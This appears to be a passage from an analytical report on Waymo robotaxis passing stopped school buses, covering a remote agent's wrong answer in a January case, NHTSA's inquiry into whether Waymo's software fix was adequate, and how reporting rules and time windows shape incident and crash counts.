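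The NTSB doesn't explain in its account why the agent was wrong. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated video. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely cause, because Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, not Michigan. An ordinary video delay of 150 milliseconds wouldn't explain the wrong answer if the stop arms had been out the whole time. A frozen picture, a poor view of the bus or carelessness would explain it better, but there is no public evidence for any of them.

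The case also complicates the companies' claim that remote staff do not drive. Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car can be "in charge" of the driving while a human still does part of it. Recognising a bus's signals is part of driving, and in Austin the car relied on the agent for it. An assistant can evidently cause a dangerous manoeuvre this way without steering. Under Shi and colleagues' definitions this was still remote assistance, because the agent's answer went to the software that interprets the scene.

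In the autumn cases, the software drove on too readily and a human check might have helped, whereas in January the human agent let the car proceed too readily. Requiring both the software and the agent to consider it safe before the car drove on might have avoided both kinds of mistake. This rule would usually cause little delay at a stopped school bus, but elsewhere it would leave cars stuck behind obstacles that the software had detected by mistake.

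### Incidents after the software fix

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The January case was one of these, and it suggests one way the fix could fall short, since software that reliably waits for a school bus will still drive on if a remote agent tells it the bus has no active signals.

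Nobody outside Waymo and the government can tell how common these school bus incidents are. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total is hidden in NHTSA's public filing. It also reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but there may still have been incidents, since a car can pass a bus without being cited.

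In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to describe how the software or remote assistance decides whether a car may pass a stopped bus, and to provide any video of remote staff's involvement. It sent the request about six weeks before the agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer.

### How reporting rules shape the counts

The published numbers for the school-bus cases measure different things. Waymo's count of 12 citations includes only those it linked to one software fault. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The bus in the January case had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. A district without such cameras would probably document fewer incidents even if the cars behaved the same way.

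NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, the 19 incidents could represent a failure rate of one bus in ten or one in ten thousand. Comparing the cars with human drivers requires the same information about humans. Five human-driven vehicles passed the bus in the January case, but one case is weak evidence of how often people do this.

Public files may not supply the missing data. After a Waymo car hit a student near a school in Santa Monica, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times its cars had driven through school zones. The answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's response.

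Deferring to a remote human could hardly have helped in that collision. The car was travelling at 17 mph, or 7.6 metres per second, when it braked, so it would have covered 15 metres before a remote agent who took only two seconds could respond. According to the NTSB, an agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

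The time window used can also change crash counts. According to a letter from Markey's office, NHTSA's crash-reporting rules use a 30-second window, while Tesla's own safety statistics for its driver-assistance system use a window of five seconds after the system disengages. A crash ten seconds after a driver took over would fall within NHTSA's window but not Tesla's. Drivers in Schwarz and colleagues' simulator seemed vulnerable for much longer than five seconds, so Tesla's window could leave out many crashes that a handover helped to cause.
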